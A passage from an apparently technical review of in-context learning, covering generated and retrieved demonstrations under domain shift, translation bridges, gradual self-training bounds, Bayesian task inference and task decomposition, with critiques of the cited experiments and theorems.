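| Retrieval by meaning | a labelled library | not tested | 79.7% | 38.1% |

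On mathematics, Self-ICL with seeds did as well as Self-Demos, so the extra steps in Self-Demos helped only on the tool queries. Retrieval did slightly better than either. But it drew on the benchmarks' own training sets, which contain the same kinds of problem as the tests, so the query was no longer out-of-demonstration. The comparison shows that Self-Demos can do almost as well without a good library of examples as retrieval does with one.

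Generation also depends on a fairly capable model. Yasunaga and colleagues compared generated with retrieved demonstrations on GSM8K across four GPT-3 models. Retrieval scored higher with a weak model (11% to 9%), but generation scored higher with the strongest (61% to 57%).

Their error analysis resembles the one for Self-Demos. Of 50 problems that the model got wrong, 28 had relevant and correct demonstrations, and in 12 of those 28 the new problem was too different from the examples, for instance because it was harder. Of 50 problems that the model got right, 15 had irrelevant or incorrect demonstrations, so those 15 may well have been within its competence already.

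### Retrieval when the target domain is out of reach

A company might have thousands of labelled product reviews but need to classify social media posts, for which it has no labels. Retrieval then has to take demonstrations from the reviews, and choosing those most similar to the query can work worse than choosing at random. Xu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust In-Context Learning*, tested this on BOSS, a benchmark for distribution shift in language tasks. With Llama 3.2 3B, random demonstrations gave an average accuracy of 56.0% on sentiment and 59.5% on detecting toxic language, while demonstrations chosen by similarity gave 54.6% and 53.7%.

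Their own method, DOPA, tries to find the labelled examples that would suit an unseen domain. It uses two copies of a language model, one fine-tuned on the labelled (source) domain and one left unchanged as a stand-in, or proxy, for the target domain. Each labelled text x gets a score:

S(x) = log PPL_target(x) − log PPL_source(x)

PPL stands for perplexity, which is high when a model predicts a text badly. A low score therefore means that the unchanged copy predicts the text well relative to the fine-tuned one. DOPA keeps the 800 texts with the lowest scores, starts with those most similar to the query, and adds others only if they don't make the set less varied.

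With Llama 3.2 3B, DOPA scored 59.3% on sentiment and 59.9% on toxic language, clearly beating random choice on the first task but barely on the second. The largest gains came in finding names of people, places and other entities, where GPT-4o-mini's score rose from 34.1 with random demonstrations to 44.8 with DOPA. In an ablation on two small models, removing any one of the proxy score, the similarity step or the variety rule lowered the average by 0.9 to 3.2 points.

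It is less clear why the score works. DOPA uses the unchanged model as a stand-in for every possible target, so it would keep the same 800 reviews whether the queries were social media posts or medical notes. The score seems to measure how untypical a text is of the source domain more than how close it is to the target. When Xu and colleagues plotted the selected texts by their learned representations, the texts were still closer to the source domain, so being halfway to the target in that space isn't what makes them useful.

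Xu and colleagues also try to justify the proxies with a theorem that limits the error in the log-likelihood ratio to ε_t/m_t + ε_s/m_s. Here ε is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of mismatch) between a true distribution and its proxy, m is a lower limit on their probabilities, and t and s stand for target and source. As stated, the theorem is false. Suppose the target is a coin that lands heads 55% of the time, its proxy is a fair coin, and the source proxy is perfect. The divergence is 0.005 and m is 0.45, so the error should be at most 0.011, but for tails it is |log(0.45/0.5)|, or 0.105. Replacing ε with √(ε/2) repairs the theorem. However, any particular text has such a tiny probability that the limit would be too large to be useful, so the case for DOPA rests on the experiments.

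Those experiments rank ways of choosing demonstrations, but the main comparisons don't include a zero-shot score, so they don't show that the demonstrations were better than none. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, no method averaged more than 41% accuracy, and guessing among the three answers would give about 33%. DOPA may have improved the choice of demonstrations for this task, but the models' accuracy was still too low to count as competence by any useful threshold.

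Another approach is to use a model to estimate which demonstrations would be useful. Song, Li and Xu (2026), in *Can Jev Improve Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning?*, retrieved the 20 labelled texts most similar to each query, then used a "decision model", which gives probabilities for yes-or-no judgements, to estimate how useful each text would be. With eight demonstrations, this raised average accuracy by 3.3 to 6.3 points over selecting by similarity alone. The tests used ordinary classification benchmarks and did not involve a shift between domains. The decision models were also larger, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, than the models given the demonstrations, which had 1 and 1.7 billion. A decision model that can work out the answer might favour demonstrations with the same label, which the smaller model could then copy.

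### What newer models show

The GPT-3.5 results are now mainly of historical interest. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from 2025, solves about 93% of GSM8K with no demonstrations, far more than GPT-3.5 did with any method in the table. *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that demonstrations from logic benchmarks changed Gemma's GSM8K score by at most half a point.

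The same model still benefited on a harder task, Logical Deduction, which requires working out the order of objects from a list of clues. Demonstrations from a different logic benchmark raised its accuracy from 77.7% to 90.0%. Liu and colleagues attribute such gains to shared reasoning structure, which lets the model restore a missing step in its own argument. But demonstrations from GSM8K raised accuracy on Logical Deduction by up to 11.7 points, even though school arithmetic shares little obvious structure with ordering puzzles. The gains may instead come from seeing any carefully worked solution. Demonstrations were more likely to hurt smaller models. Gemma 3 4B fell from 93.0% to 65.4% on one logic benchmark when given Logical Deduction demonstrations picked by keyword search.

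The usual filter for generated demonstrations keeps a worked solution if its final answer is right, but a model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a stricter filter. They turn each solution into a program, run it with the numbers from similar problems, and keep the demonstration only if most of the program's answers are correct. This requires labelled problems, so it doesn't suit a user who has only a query. On a harder variant of GSM8K, Llama 3 8B scored 58.5% with handwritten demonstrations, 63.7% with generated ones that passed the usual filter, and 66.0% with generated ones that passed the stricter filter. On questions about dates, however, the strictly filtered demonstrations gave 62.8%, while a plain instruction to reason step by step gave 70.8%.

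Demonstrations seem to make a larger difference when they contain facts about an unfamiliar system. *Environment Maps* (2026) tested an AI agent on tasks in software such as GitLab, a platform for managing code. On 633 tasks without a recorded human solution, the agent succeeded 12.6% of the time without help and 23.1% with recordings of people doing other tasks. These tasks were out-of-demonstration in much the same sense as the queries in OOD-Toolset, but the recordings came from people who had used the software. A structured map of the software raised the success rate to 26.9%, which suggests that the agent benefited from the information and didn't particularly need it as examples.

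Tool developers now treat examples as a supplement to good documentation. Anthropic's developer guide, *Define tools*, puts clear descriptions first and suggests adding examples for tools with complex inputs. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (November 2025) reports that such examples raised accuracy on complex parameters from 72% to 90% in internal tests. They help most when a tool has conventions that its formal specification doesn't express, and less when it takes a single parameter or a standard format. A developer who knows those conventions can write them into an example, but a model without that information would have to guess.

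## Chains of examples that approach the query step by step

Self-Demos generates its demonstrations independently of one another. A more ambitious form of interpolation builds a chain of intermediate cases between something the model does well and the query, with each case close to the one before. The model answers them in order, and each answer serves as a demonstration for the next case. (Splitting a query into subtasks is a different technique, because its steps are parts of the query rather than cases similar to it.) Small steps might let the model answer a query it can't answer directly. But nobody checks the intermediate answers, so an early mistake stays in the prompt as an example to follow.

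### Translating along a bridge of sentences

Choi, Yoo and Lee (2024) used such chains to translate from English in *BridG MT*. They collected 100 sentences that the model already translated well according to CometKiwi, a neural network that rates translations without a human translation for comparison. For each query, software picks the three sentences most similar to it, and another model, Qwen2 72B, rewrites each one step by step until it is identical to the query. Choi and colleagues call the resulting list a bridge. One seven-sentence bridge starts with "I am happy that there are people willing to support me", moves through support in general, positive changes and improved conditions in test subjects, and ends with a remark about mice that used to be diabetic.

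The translating model translates each bridge in order, with the earlier sentences and its own translations of them in the prompt. It then translates the query again, using the results from the three bridges as demonstrations. Finally, the method uses CometKiwi to compare this translation with one made without demonstrations and keeps the better one.

Choi and colleagues tested four 2024 models on up to seven languages. The table gives the results for GPT-3.5. xCOMET is a neural network that compares the model's translation with a human one, while BLEU counts the words and phrases the two share. The few-shot column shows the best of the scores with 15, 30 and 50 human-translated demonstrations.

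| Language | xCOMET, no demonstrations | xCOMET, few-shot | xCOMET, BridG MT | BLEU, no demonstrations | BLEU, BridG MT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 97.6 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 40.5 | 40.9 |
| Chinese | 91.3 | 92.2 | 92.6 | 45.6 | 46.4 |
| Korean | 89.5 | 90.9 | 92.6 | 27.9 | 29.0 |
| Swahili | 81.2 | 82.1 | 83.7 | 32.9 | 33.3 |
| Hindi | 71.9 | 73.1 | 77.9 | 23.1 | 23.7 |
| Bengali | 68.7 | 69.7 | 75.4 | 10.0 | 11.1 |
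| Marathi | 44.5 | 45.5 | 53.1 | 5.9 | 8.0 |

The method raised xCOMET scores most where GPT-3.5 was weakest. The BLEU gains were much smaller, and for some models BLEU fell. For Llama 3.1 70B translating into Hindi, the method raised xCOMET from 79.4 to 84.5 but lowered BLEU from 29.1 to 28.1.

### How much the bridge contributes

The final filter, which chooses between two translations, can raise scores even if the bridges do nothing useful, and the few-shot baselines didn't have one. A separate test on Korean measured the parts of the method separately. GPT-3.5 scored 89.5 without demonstrations, 90.7 with a single bridge and no filter, 91.2 with three bridges combined, and 92.5 with three bridges and the filter. A single bridge therefore accounts for 1.2 of the 3 points gained, and it did slightly worse than 50 human-translated demonstrations (90.9).

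The filter kept the bridge translation for 497 of the 911 sentences, and these scored 5.6 points higher on average than the plain translations. Given the overall averages, the 414 rejected translations must have scored about 2.9 points lower than the plain ones. So the chains made a large share of translations worse, and the method depends on a second model to filter them out.

Choosing among several translations can also work without any bridge. The quality-aware decoding baseline has the model translate the query several times and selects one version. BridG MT beat it on xCOMET throughout, but quality-aware decoding scored higher on BLEU with GPT-3.5 in German, Swahili, Bengali and Marathi, and with Llama 3.1 70B in Hindi (30.1 against 28.1). CometKiwi and xCOMET belong to the same family of metrics, so filtering with CometKiwi probably favours BridG MT on xCOMET.

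It is also doubtful that the bridges are gradual. The prompt for writing them contains three model bridges. One restates news about Georgia's parliament eight times, then jumps to abandoned buildings and a sunken ferry. Choi and colleagues measured how much closer each sentence came to the query in a learned representation, and found that the average progress per step was generally positive. But an English bridge ends at the query, so its steps must add up to the whole distance from the start to the query, and their average would be positive even if the bridge consisted of eight restatements and a jump.

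A shortened version used one start sentence and kept only the first, middle and last sentences of its bridge. Averaged over all models and languages, it scored 80.0, compared with 81.4 for the full method and 76.4 for no demonstrations, so a single intermediate sentence gave about 70% of the gain. The ablations don't test the same number of self-translated sentences on unrelated subjects, which would show whether closeness to the query matters. In a timing test with Llama 3.1 8B as the translator, the full method took about 44 seconds per sentence, compared with 1.7 for a plain translation.

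### Retraining on one's own labels

The best theory of such chains comes from gradual domain adaptation, a branch of machine learning that adapts a classifier to data that changes over time. The classifier is first trained on labelled examples from a source domain, such as old photographs, and has to work on a target domain, such as recent ones. Unlabelled intermediate domains lie between the two. In gradual self-training, the current classifier labels the next domain's examples at each step, and a new classifier is trained on those labels.

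An invented example shows why the steps can matter. One class of points is clustered at 12 o'clock on a clock face and another at 6 o'clock, and a classifier separates them with a horizontal line through the centre. In the target domain, the clusters have moved clockwise to 4 and 10 o'clock, which puts both on the wrong side of the line, so the classifier mislabels every point. Retraining on its own labels doesn't help, because they are consistently swapped. But if the classifier is also given the clusters at each hour in between, it labels them correctly at 1 and 7 o'clock, and retraining on those labels tilts the line to match. After four such steps, it labels every point correctly.

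Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020) proved in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* that a classifier can make no errors on its source domain and still get every example wrong after two steps of gradual shift. In their construction, self-training directly on the target doesn't correct any of these errors.

They found the same pattern in experiments. They trained a network to classify American yearbook photos by gender using pictures from 1905 to 1935, then tested it on pictures from 1969 to 1973. Accuracy was 75% without adaptation, 77% after self-training directly on the later pictures and 84% after self-training through the years in order. For handwritten digits rotated by up to 60 degrees, the figures were 32%, 33% and 88%. Self-training on all the unlabelled digits in one pool gave only 38%, so most of the benefit came from the order rather than the extra data.

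The examples themselves also have to change gradually, not just the proportions in which they are mixed. In another version of the digit experiment, Kumar and colleagues made the intermediate domains by mixing upright and fully rotated images, raising the rotated share by 5 percentage points each time. No image was half rotated, and accuracy was 33.5%, practically the same as for direct adaptation. The bridge from Georgia's parliament to the sunken ferry has the same defect.

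### How errors grow along the chain

Suppose a classifier starts with 1% error and each step multiplies its error by 1.5. The error is about 5% after four steps and 26% after eight (1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6). If each step instead adds half a percentage point, the same increase as in the first step above, the error after eight steps is only 5%. Whether long chains are practical depends largely on whether each step multiplies the error or adds a fixed amount to it.

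The main theorem of Kumar and colleagues allows multiplication. For one step, it states:

new loss ≤ 2/(1 − ρR) × old loss + α* + sampling error

The loss counts both wrong answers and correct ones that are too close to the boundary. Here ρ is the furthest any point moves in the step, and 1/R is the margin, the distance that training is meant to keep between the boundary and the data. The theorem requires ρ < 1/R. The term α* is the lowest loss any allowed classifier could reach on the new domain, and the sampling error shrinks with more unlabelled examples.

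The multiplier is never below 2, so for a chain of eight steps that starts at a loss of 1%, the theorem's bound on the final loss is at least 256%, which guarantees nothing. The loss can in fact grow exponentially, though more slowly than this. Kumar and colleagues constructed a case in which it is at least 8% after eight steps and then doubles every two steps until it reaches 50%. Exponential growth isn't inevitable, however. When each class forms a round bell-shaped cloud and unlabelled data is unlimited, a classifier that starts close enough to the best one becomes the best one for the target.

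Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, replaced the multiplication with addition:

target error ≤ ε₀ + O(TΔ + T/√n) + Õ(1/√(nT))

Here ε₀ is the error on the source, T the number of steps, Δ the average distance between neighbouring domains and n the number of unlabelled examples in each domain. Õ omits logarithmic and constant factors. TΔ is the total path length, and T/√n is the error that builds up because each retraining uses a limited sample. The last term reflects the benefit of more total data.

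This is an exponential improvement in T, but the older theorem is still useful. Wang and colleagues also prove that a fixed classifier's error changes by at most a constant times the distance between two domains. A classifier that never adapts therefore has a guarantee of ε₀ plus a constant times the distance from source to target, and no path can be shorter than that distance. Apart from constants, the new bound for eight steps is no better than the bound for not adapting at all. The older theorem explains why the gradual route can succeed where the direct one fails. If the classes are fully separable, the initial loss is zero and data is unlimited, the loss stays at zero however long the path is.

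### Few large steps or many small ones

Using more steps makes each shift smaller, but each step adds a round of retraining. Suppose a classifier with 1% error is adapted in steps to images rotated by 60 degrees. Suppose also that each retraining adds 0.5 percentage points of error, and that a step of d degrees adds another d²/100 points.

| Steps | Degrees per step | Added by retraining | Added by rotation | Final error |
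|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 0.5 | 36 | 37.5% |
| 2 | 30 | 1 | 18 | 20% |
| 4 | 15 | 2 | 9 | 12% |
| 8 | 7.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 9.5% |
| 20 | 3 | 10 | 1.8 | 12.8% |

Intermediate steps are worthwhile only if damage grows faster than the size of the shift. Eight steps are best here because doubling the angle is assumed to quadruple the damage. If damage were proportional to the angle, the rotation would add the same total damage however it was divided, and a single step would be best.

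In experiments by Wang and colleagues, target error on each of four datasets first fell and then rose as the number of steps grew. Their formula usually sets the best number of steps to the fewest that keep the average step within the allowed limit, which is the path length divided by that limit. *Pave Your Own Path* (2025), which extends the theory to graphs, recommends fewer steps for a model that tolerates shifts well and more for one that doesn't. In *Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2026), accuracy rose with the number of intermediate domains and then levelled off.

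The path should also be as short as possible, since detours add distance without bringing the target closer. *Gradual Domain Adaptation* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2023) recommends spacing the intermediate domains evenly along the shortest path. Where real intermediate domains are missing, its method creates them by pairing source examples with target examples and interpolating linearly between their representations. The additive bound depends only on the average step, so it gives no reason for even spacing. The older theorem does, because it requires every step to stay within the margin, and equal steps keep the largest one as small as possible.

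### What carries over to prompts

In gradual self-training, the unlabelled examples show where the boundary should move. On the clock face, a cluster at 1 o'clock shows the new position of its class, which a single point could hardly do. A bridge has only one sentence per step, and another English sentence gives little information about how to translate it into Marathi. Bridges therefore largely lack the main mechanism that keeps a classifier accurate as the data shift.

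A model with fixed weights can in principle do something like self-training inside a prompt. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained small attention models on prompts in which most examples had no label (*When and How Unlabeled Data Provably Improve In-Context Learning*). One-layer models ignored the unlabelled examples, even with about 10,000 of them, but deeper models used them in a way that resembles repeatedly guessing labels and refitting. *Unlabeled Data Can Provably Enhance In-Context Learning of Transformers* (Liu, 2026) proves a similar result for transformers that write out intermediate steps. However, each of Li and colleagues' prompts contains many examples of a single unchanging task, rather than a gradual shift with one example per step.

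A prompt also keeps its first demonstration through the last step, whereas each new classifier in gradual self-training learns only from the latest labels and can lose what the original labels taught. The self-training bounds therefore don't predict how fast errors grow in a chain of prompts or how many intermediate demonstrations work best.

When a model's earlier answers stay in its context, its mistakes stay too, and they can make later answers less accurate. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total over 100 turns and replaced their earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. A turn counted as correct if the latest addition was right, even if the previous total was wrong, so carried-over errors don't explain the drop.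 Models with more than 200 billion parameters had the same problem, but Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Deleting the history helped the other models, but in a chain of demonstrations that would delete the demonstrations too.

A wrong answer in a chain can mislead even a reasoning model, though it doesn't always. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models a wrong solution to a problem and told them to check it before solving the problem themselves. On hard questions from a 2024 mathematics competition, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy fell from 52% to 18%, while GPT-5's barely changed (89% to 88%). On questions from the following year, GPT-5 fell from 88% to 82%. The wrong solutions were for the same problem the model had to solve, which probably makes them more misleading than a mistake on a neighbouring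 case. On the other hand, *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) reports that a model's own worked solutions helped it more than those supplied with the dataset, even when some of its own had wrong final answers.

The advice about the path carries over better than the formulas do. Steps have to be small in the respect that makes the query hard, extra steps have drawbacks, and a chain can't correct a mistake that all its answers share. Suppose the library's only seed is the ambiguous 303 for 3 March, and the model reads it as a month and day instead of a count of days. Moving towards 10 June a month at a time, it labels 10 March as 310, 10 April as 410 and 10 May as 510, and then answers 610. The correct numbers are 296, 265, 235 and 204. Every step is small and each answer agrees with the ones before it, so when the model reaches the query, the prompt contains four demonstrations that fit the wrong rule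 and one that fits the right rule. Checking the first generated answer against the library's software would have exposed the mistake.

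## Identifying a known task and combining known steps

The library chain went wrong because its only seed, 303 for 3 March, fitted two date rules equally well. According to an influential theory of in-context learning, a model uses demonstrations mostly to choose between such rules. The model has already learned a set of tasks in training, and the demonstrations are evidence about which one applies. This would explain how a few examples can have a large effect without changing the weights. It would also mean that demonstrations can't select a task the model didn't learn in training.

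### Demonstrations as evidence

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) point out in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* that a biography tends to move from a name to a nationality and then to an occupation, so a model predicts the next words better if it can infer that a text is a biography. The same inference works on a prompt that describes Albert Einstein as German and Mahatma Gandhi as Indian and then ends with "Marie Curie was". Both complete sentences fit the pattern of a biography, so "Polish" is the likely next word.

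In Bayesian terms, the pattern is a latent task, which the model can't observe and has to infer. Bayes' rule gives the belief in a task t after the demonstrations D:

P(t | D) ∝ P(t) × P(D | t)

The prior, P(t), reflects how common the task was in training. The likelihood, P(D | t), is how probable these demonstrations would be if t were the task. The sign ∝ means the results must be rescaled so that the beliefs in all tasks add up to 1. The model's prediction is then an average of the predictions for each task, weighted by the belief in that task.

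Suppose two tasks start out equally likely, and each demonstration is 1.1 times as probable under task A as under task B. Eight demonstrations give a ratio of 1.1⁸, or about 2.14, which raises the probability of A from 50% to only 68%. If each demonstration is instead 3 times as probable under A, the ratio is 3⁸, or 6,561, and the probability of A rises to 99.98%. A demonstration that fits both tasks equally well, like the library's 303, has a ratio of 1, so repeating it even a hundred times would leave the probabilities unchanged.

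Rare tasks need more evidence. If A starts with a prior of one in a million and B has the rest, A becomes the more likely task after 13 demonstrations that each favor it by 3 to 1, or after 145 that each favor it by 1.1 to 1. But if A's prior is exactly zero, its probability stays at zero however many demonstrations the prompt contains.

Prompts with demonstrations are also unlike ordinary text. A biography wouldn't normally follow "German" with "Mahatma Gandhi", and such joins can mislead a model about what it is predicting. Xie and colleagues prove that with unlimited demonstrations the model's prediction becomes the best possible one, provided each demonstration carries more information about the task than the joins can obscure. Some of this information comes from the inputs alone, which is one reason longer demonstrations can help and randomly labelled ones can still be useful.

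### A prior of zero

The theorem assumes that the task belongs to the family of tasks in training. To see what happens when it doesn't, Xie and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial text generated from five latent tasks. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the demonstrations when the prompts used those five tasks, but in-context learning failed when the prompts used five new ones.

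However, training a model to tell only five tasks apart does little to make it learn anything more general. Small transformers trained on many more tasks sometimes depart from the Bayesian ideal, so a zero prior, which strictly rules out a task in theory, may not rule it out for a trained network.

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, relaxed some of the idealised assumptions. Their theorem allows for imperfect pretraining and covers a much wider class of task mixtures. It also guarantees good predictions from a finite number of demonstrations, and this number grows only polynomially as the permitted error shrinks. But it requires every task's prior to be above some positive minimum. Since priors add up to 1, a minimum of one in a million allows at most a million tasks. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation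 Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian account to large language models and also uses it to describe activation steering, in which researchers directly change a network's internal values.

### When the instruction is unfamiliar

*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) presents a theory of what happens outside the pretraining support. It distinguishes an unfamiliar task from an unfamiliar instruction for a familiar task. An instruction is supported for a task if pretraining paired the two with positive probability, so an instruction made of common words can still be unsupported. In Indian English, for example, "please revert with the numbers" is a request for a reply, but in text about programming "revert" mostly means "undo". If pretraining never paired the word with the task of writing a reply, the instruction is unsupported for that task.

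For supported instructions, the error after N demonstrations satisfies:

|M(y | z) − P(y | x, t*)| ≤ βe^(−αN) + ε

M(y | z) is the probability the real model gives an answer y after the prompt z, and P(y | x, t*) is the probability y should have under the correct task t* for the query x. The rate α measures how strongly each demonstration supports the correct task over the closest alternative. In the example with two tasks, α is the natural logarithm of the ratio, which is about 0.1 for a ratio of 1.1 to 1 and about 1.1 for a ratio of 3 to 1. The factor β covers everything that doesn't change with N, such as the prior. The last term, ε, is the gap between the real model and an ideal Bayesian predictor, and adding demonstrations may not reduce it. The bound holds once N is large enough.

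An unsupported instruction has zero probability under the correct task, so Bayes' rule eliminates that task whatever the demonstrations show. Tong and colleagues therefore replace the zero with a finite penalty. They draw a straight line in embedding space from a supported instruction to the unsupported one and extend the relative scores of the tasks along it. Pretraining data can't determine the penalty, because the instruction never occurs with the task in that data, so the penalty is an assumption about how a model extends what it has learned.

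Under that assumption, one odd instruction puts a fixed penalty on the right task, while each demonstration adds evidence for it. Suppose the instruction favours the wrong task by 1,000 to 1 and each demonstration favours the right one by 3 to 1. After six demonstrations the wrong task is still ahead, but the probability of the right task reaches 87% after eight and 99.8% after twelve. Repeating the same instruction beside every demonstration doesn't increase the penalty, because the copies count in the theory as a single choice of wording.

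If every demonstration has a different odd instruction, each instruction can add its own penalty. With penalties of 4 to 1, each new demonstration lowers the belief in the right task, which falls from 50% to 9% after eight demonstrations. With penalties of 2 to 1, it rises to 96%. So varying instructions can still work, but only if the demonstrations add more evidence for the right task than the instructions remove.

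Tong and colleagues returned to their test of Qwen3-235B on additions with the wrong operator, this time tracking the log-probability the model gave the correct digits, a measure of its confidence. When every addition used a multiplication sign, confidence recovered as they added demonstrations. When they mixed wrong signs at random, it stayed low and fluctuated, even after dozens of demonstrations. This pattern fits the theory, but they don't report how many additions the model got right, and nobody can check whether Qwen's training data lacked sums written with a multiplication sign.

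The evidence for treating copies of an instruction as one choice is weaker. In small transformers trained on prompts with varying numbers of copies, the output depended on the number of distinct instructions but not detectably on the number of copies. However, each distinct instruction shifted the log-odds between two tasks by only about 0.0003, while the paper's definitions imply a shift of about 2.6.

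Another experiment measured the gap between the Bayesian ideal and small transformers trained on three arithmetic tasks, for which the ideal prediction can be calculated. For an instruction close to a supported one, at a quarter of the typical distance between supported instructions, the largest gap in probability was about 0.10 after 64 demonstrations. With enough demonstrations, the ideal predictor can overcome an instruction far from any supported one, but these models didn't. At four times the typical distance, their largest gap after 64 demonstrations was 0.56, slightly more than after a single demonstration.

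### How much each demonstration reveals

The rate α depends on the demonstrations in the prompt. In the earlier example with countries and cities, α is small for Tokyo and Paris, which fit both rules, and large for Sydney and Istanbul, which fit only one.

In the test on countries and sports, adding demonstrations helped only when they identified the rule. Qwen3-235B's accuracy rose from 42.1% to 60.2% when identifying demonstrations increased from two to eight, but fell from 26.5% to 20.2% with the same increase in ambiguous ones. If each ambiguous demonstration had just added a little evidence for the rule, accuracy should have risen slightly. Some may have suggested a different rule, such as naming the country's most popular sport instead of its traditional one.

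A cleaner version uses arithmetic with remainders after division by 17. The correct task is addition, and the alternatives are subtraction and multiplication. The input (0, 0) gives 0 under all three, so it doesn't help identify the task, while other inputs give a different answer under each. Tong and colleagues varied the share of demonstrations that used these identifying inputs. When it was a quarter, an ideal predictor with eight demonstrations still assigned 7.5% probability to the wrong tasks, mainly because one prompt in ten contained no identifying demonstration. Trained transformers had an error of 45% in the same setting. When every demonstration was identifying, their error fell to 6%, and with 64 demonstrations to 0.3%. The transformers followed the ranking the theory predicted but needed far more evidence than the ideal predictor.

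### Getting past the zero prior

More or better demonstrations can't help the ideal predictor with a task whose prior is zero. Tong and colleagues get around this by not asking for the whole task at once. If the task is a sequence of steps that each occurred in pretraining, the model only has to identify and carry out one familiar step at a time.

The library's date rule may be new as a whole, but its steps are familiar. Each demonstration shows the result of every step. For the subtraction step, the prompt contains only an instruction to subtract, the subtractions from the demonstrations, and 161, the day of the year for 10 June. The answer, 204, becomes the input to the next step. The model never needs a prior for the complete rule.

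For a plan with K steps, the bound adds up the errors:

error ≤ Σₖ (βₖe^(−αₖN) + εₖ)

Each step has its own evidence rate αₖ, fixed factor βₖ and gap εₖ between the real model and the ideal. More demonstrations shrink the first part of each term, at a rate that depends on how clearly they identify that step. They don't shrink the gaps, and a longer plan has more of them.

Suppose each of ten steps fails 2% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten steps succeed with probability 0.98¹⁰, or 81.7%, so the plan fails 18.3% of the time. The bound gives 20%, the worst case, which occurs when no two steps fail together. With fifty such independent steps, the plan fails 64% of the time. A single unreliable step can matter more than many extra reliable ones. If one of the ten steps fails half the time, the plan fails 58% of the time.

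Real failures may not be independent. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents on long tasks, calls independent compounding a useful null model but not a confirmed law. It describes a split between runs that go well and those that derail completely. If the same runs tend to fail at several steps, the total failure rate is lower than 18.3%, but checking a few steps of a successful run reveals little about other runs.

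### Seven-digit addition

Tong and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 3.2 3B with two plans for adding seven-digit numbers. They first trained the model on 20,000 six-digit additions. One plan splits off the last digits. To add 1,234,561 and 1,323,212, the model adds 123,456 and 132,321, multiplies the result by 10 to get 2,557,770, adds 1 and 2 to get 3, and combines the two results. The model received 10,000 training examples for each of these operations.

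The other plan splits off the millions. The model adds 1,000,000 and 1,000,000, then 234,561 and 323,212, and combines the results. This plan requires intermediate seven-digit additions, for which the model had no extra training, even though it looks at least as easy to a person.

Splitting off the last digits gave better results than answering directly, while splitting off the millions gave worse results. With the trained plan, the early steps were almost always right, and most errors came when the model combined the results at the end. With the untrained plan, accuracy fell with each step. So a correct plan can make a model less reliable if it contains a step the model can't carry out.

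The comparison doesn't isolate the value of decomposition, because the successful plan's operations had thousands of training examples and the direct answer didn't. In another, better-controlled experiment, Tong and colleagues trained small transformers on only three tasks, computed as remainders after division by 17: x + 1, 2x and x − 3. Applied in that order, these turn x into 2x − 1, which was never a training task. They compared this plan with a direct answer and with another three-step plan (x + 2, then 2x − 2, then x − 3) that gives the same result but starts with two untrained steps.

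| Demonstrations | Error, direct answer | Error, trained steps | Error, two untrained steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.4% | 45.6% | 87.7% |
| 4 | 97.4% | 7.2% | 87.7% |
| 16 | 96.3% | 1.6% | 90.4% |
| 64 | 96.5% | 0.8% | 89.8% |

Guessing would be wrong about 94% of the time, so demonstrations of the complete task had no useful effect. Having three steps wasn't enough, since the plan with untrained steps also failed. With four demonstrations, the step errors summed to 7.4%, close to the final error of 7.2%. This is a clear example of a zero prior and a way around it. But a model trained on only three functions is an extreme case, and a large language model has probably been trained on many functions similar to 2x − 1.

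### Where the plan comes from

The theorem assumes that someone supplies both the plan and demonstrations that show the intermediate results. Finding the plan can be the hard part. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes agents that understand a goal but divide it into wrong, incomplete or badly ordered steps. In *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), every model tested was less accurate at predicting the next three steps than at predicting only the next one.

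A model can still fail when it has a plan, though. Sinha and colleagues gave models the plan and the knowledge they needed for their running-total task, and accuracy still fell as the task grew longer. *LEAD* (2026) reports the same problem on long puzzles with simple steps, and concludes that stable execution requires breaking up the work.

Least-to-most prompting (2022) uses one set of demonstrations to show the model how to divide a problem into simpler ones, and another to show how to solve those. The model answers the simpler problems in order, and each answer is added to the prompt for the next. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) illustrates this with SCAN, a test in which a model translates commands into sequences of actions. To translate "look around right thrice and walk twice", the model first translates "look right", then "look around right", then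 "look around right thrice", and finally "walk twice".

*Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli et al., 2022) tested the method on the part of SCAN with the longest action sequences. A GPT-3 model made for code scored 99.7% with the method and 16.2% with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. The comparison shows how much a good decomposition can achieve, but the researchers provided most of the decomposition. Eight demonstrations taught the model how to divide commands, and 14 more were meant to cover the meaning of every construction in SCAN's grammar, which has only 20 rules.

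Errors still built up on another task, in which the model had to join the last letters of a list of words. Accuracy was 94.0% for four words and 74.0% for twelve, whereas a constant 6% risk of error per four words would have given 83% for twelve. In most of its mistakes, the model followed the right plan but dropped or repeated a letter when joining them. Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting reached 31.8% for twelve words with two demonstrations and 38.4% with eight.

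### Combining parts from different demonstrations

Users rarely have a complete set of worked steps. More often, each demonstration shows a different part of what the query needs. For example, a model might have to interpret "Book a meeting with Jake's supervisor" after seeing examples of booking a meeting with Jake and of finding Jake's supervisor. Researchers call success on such queries compositional generalization.

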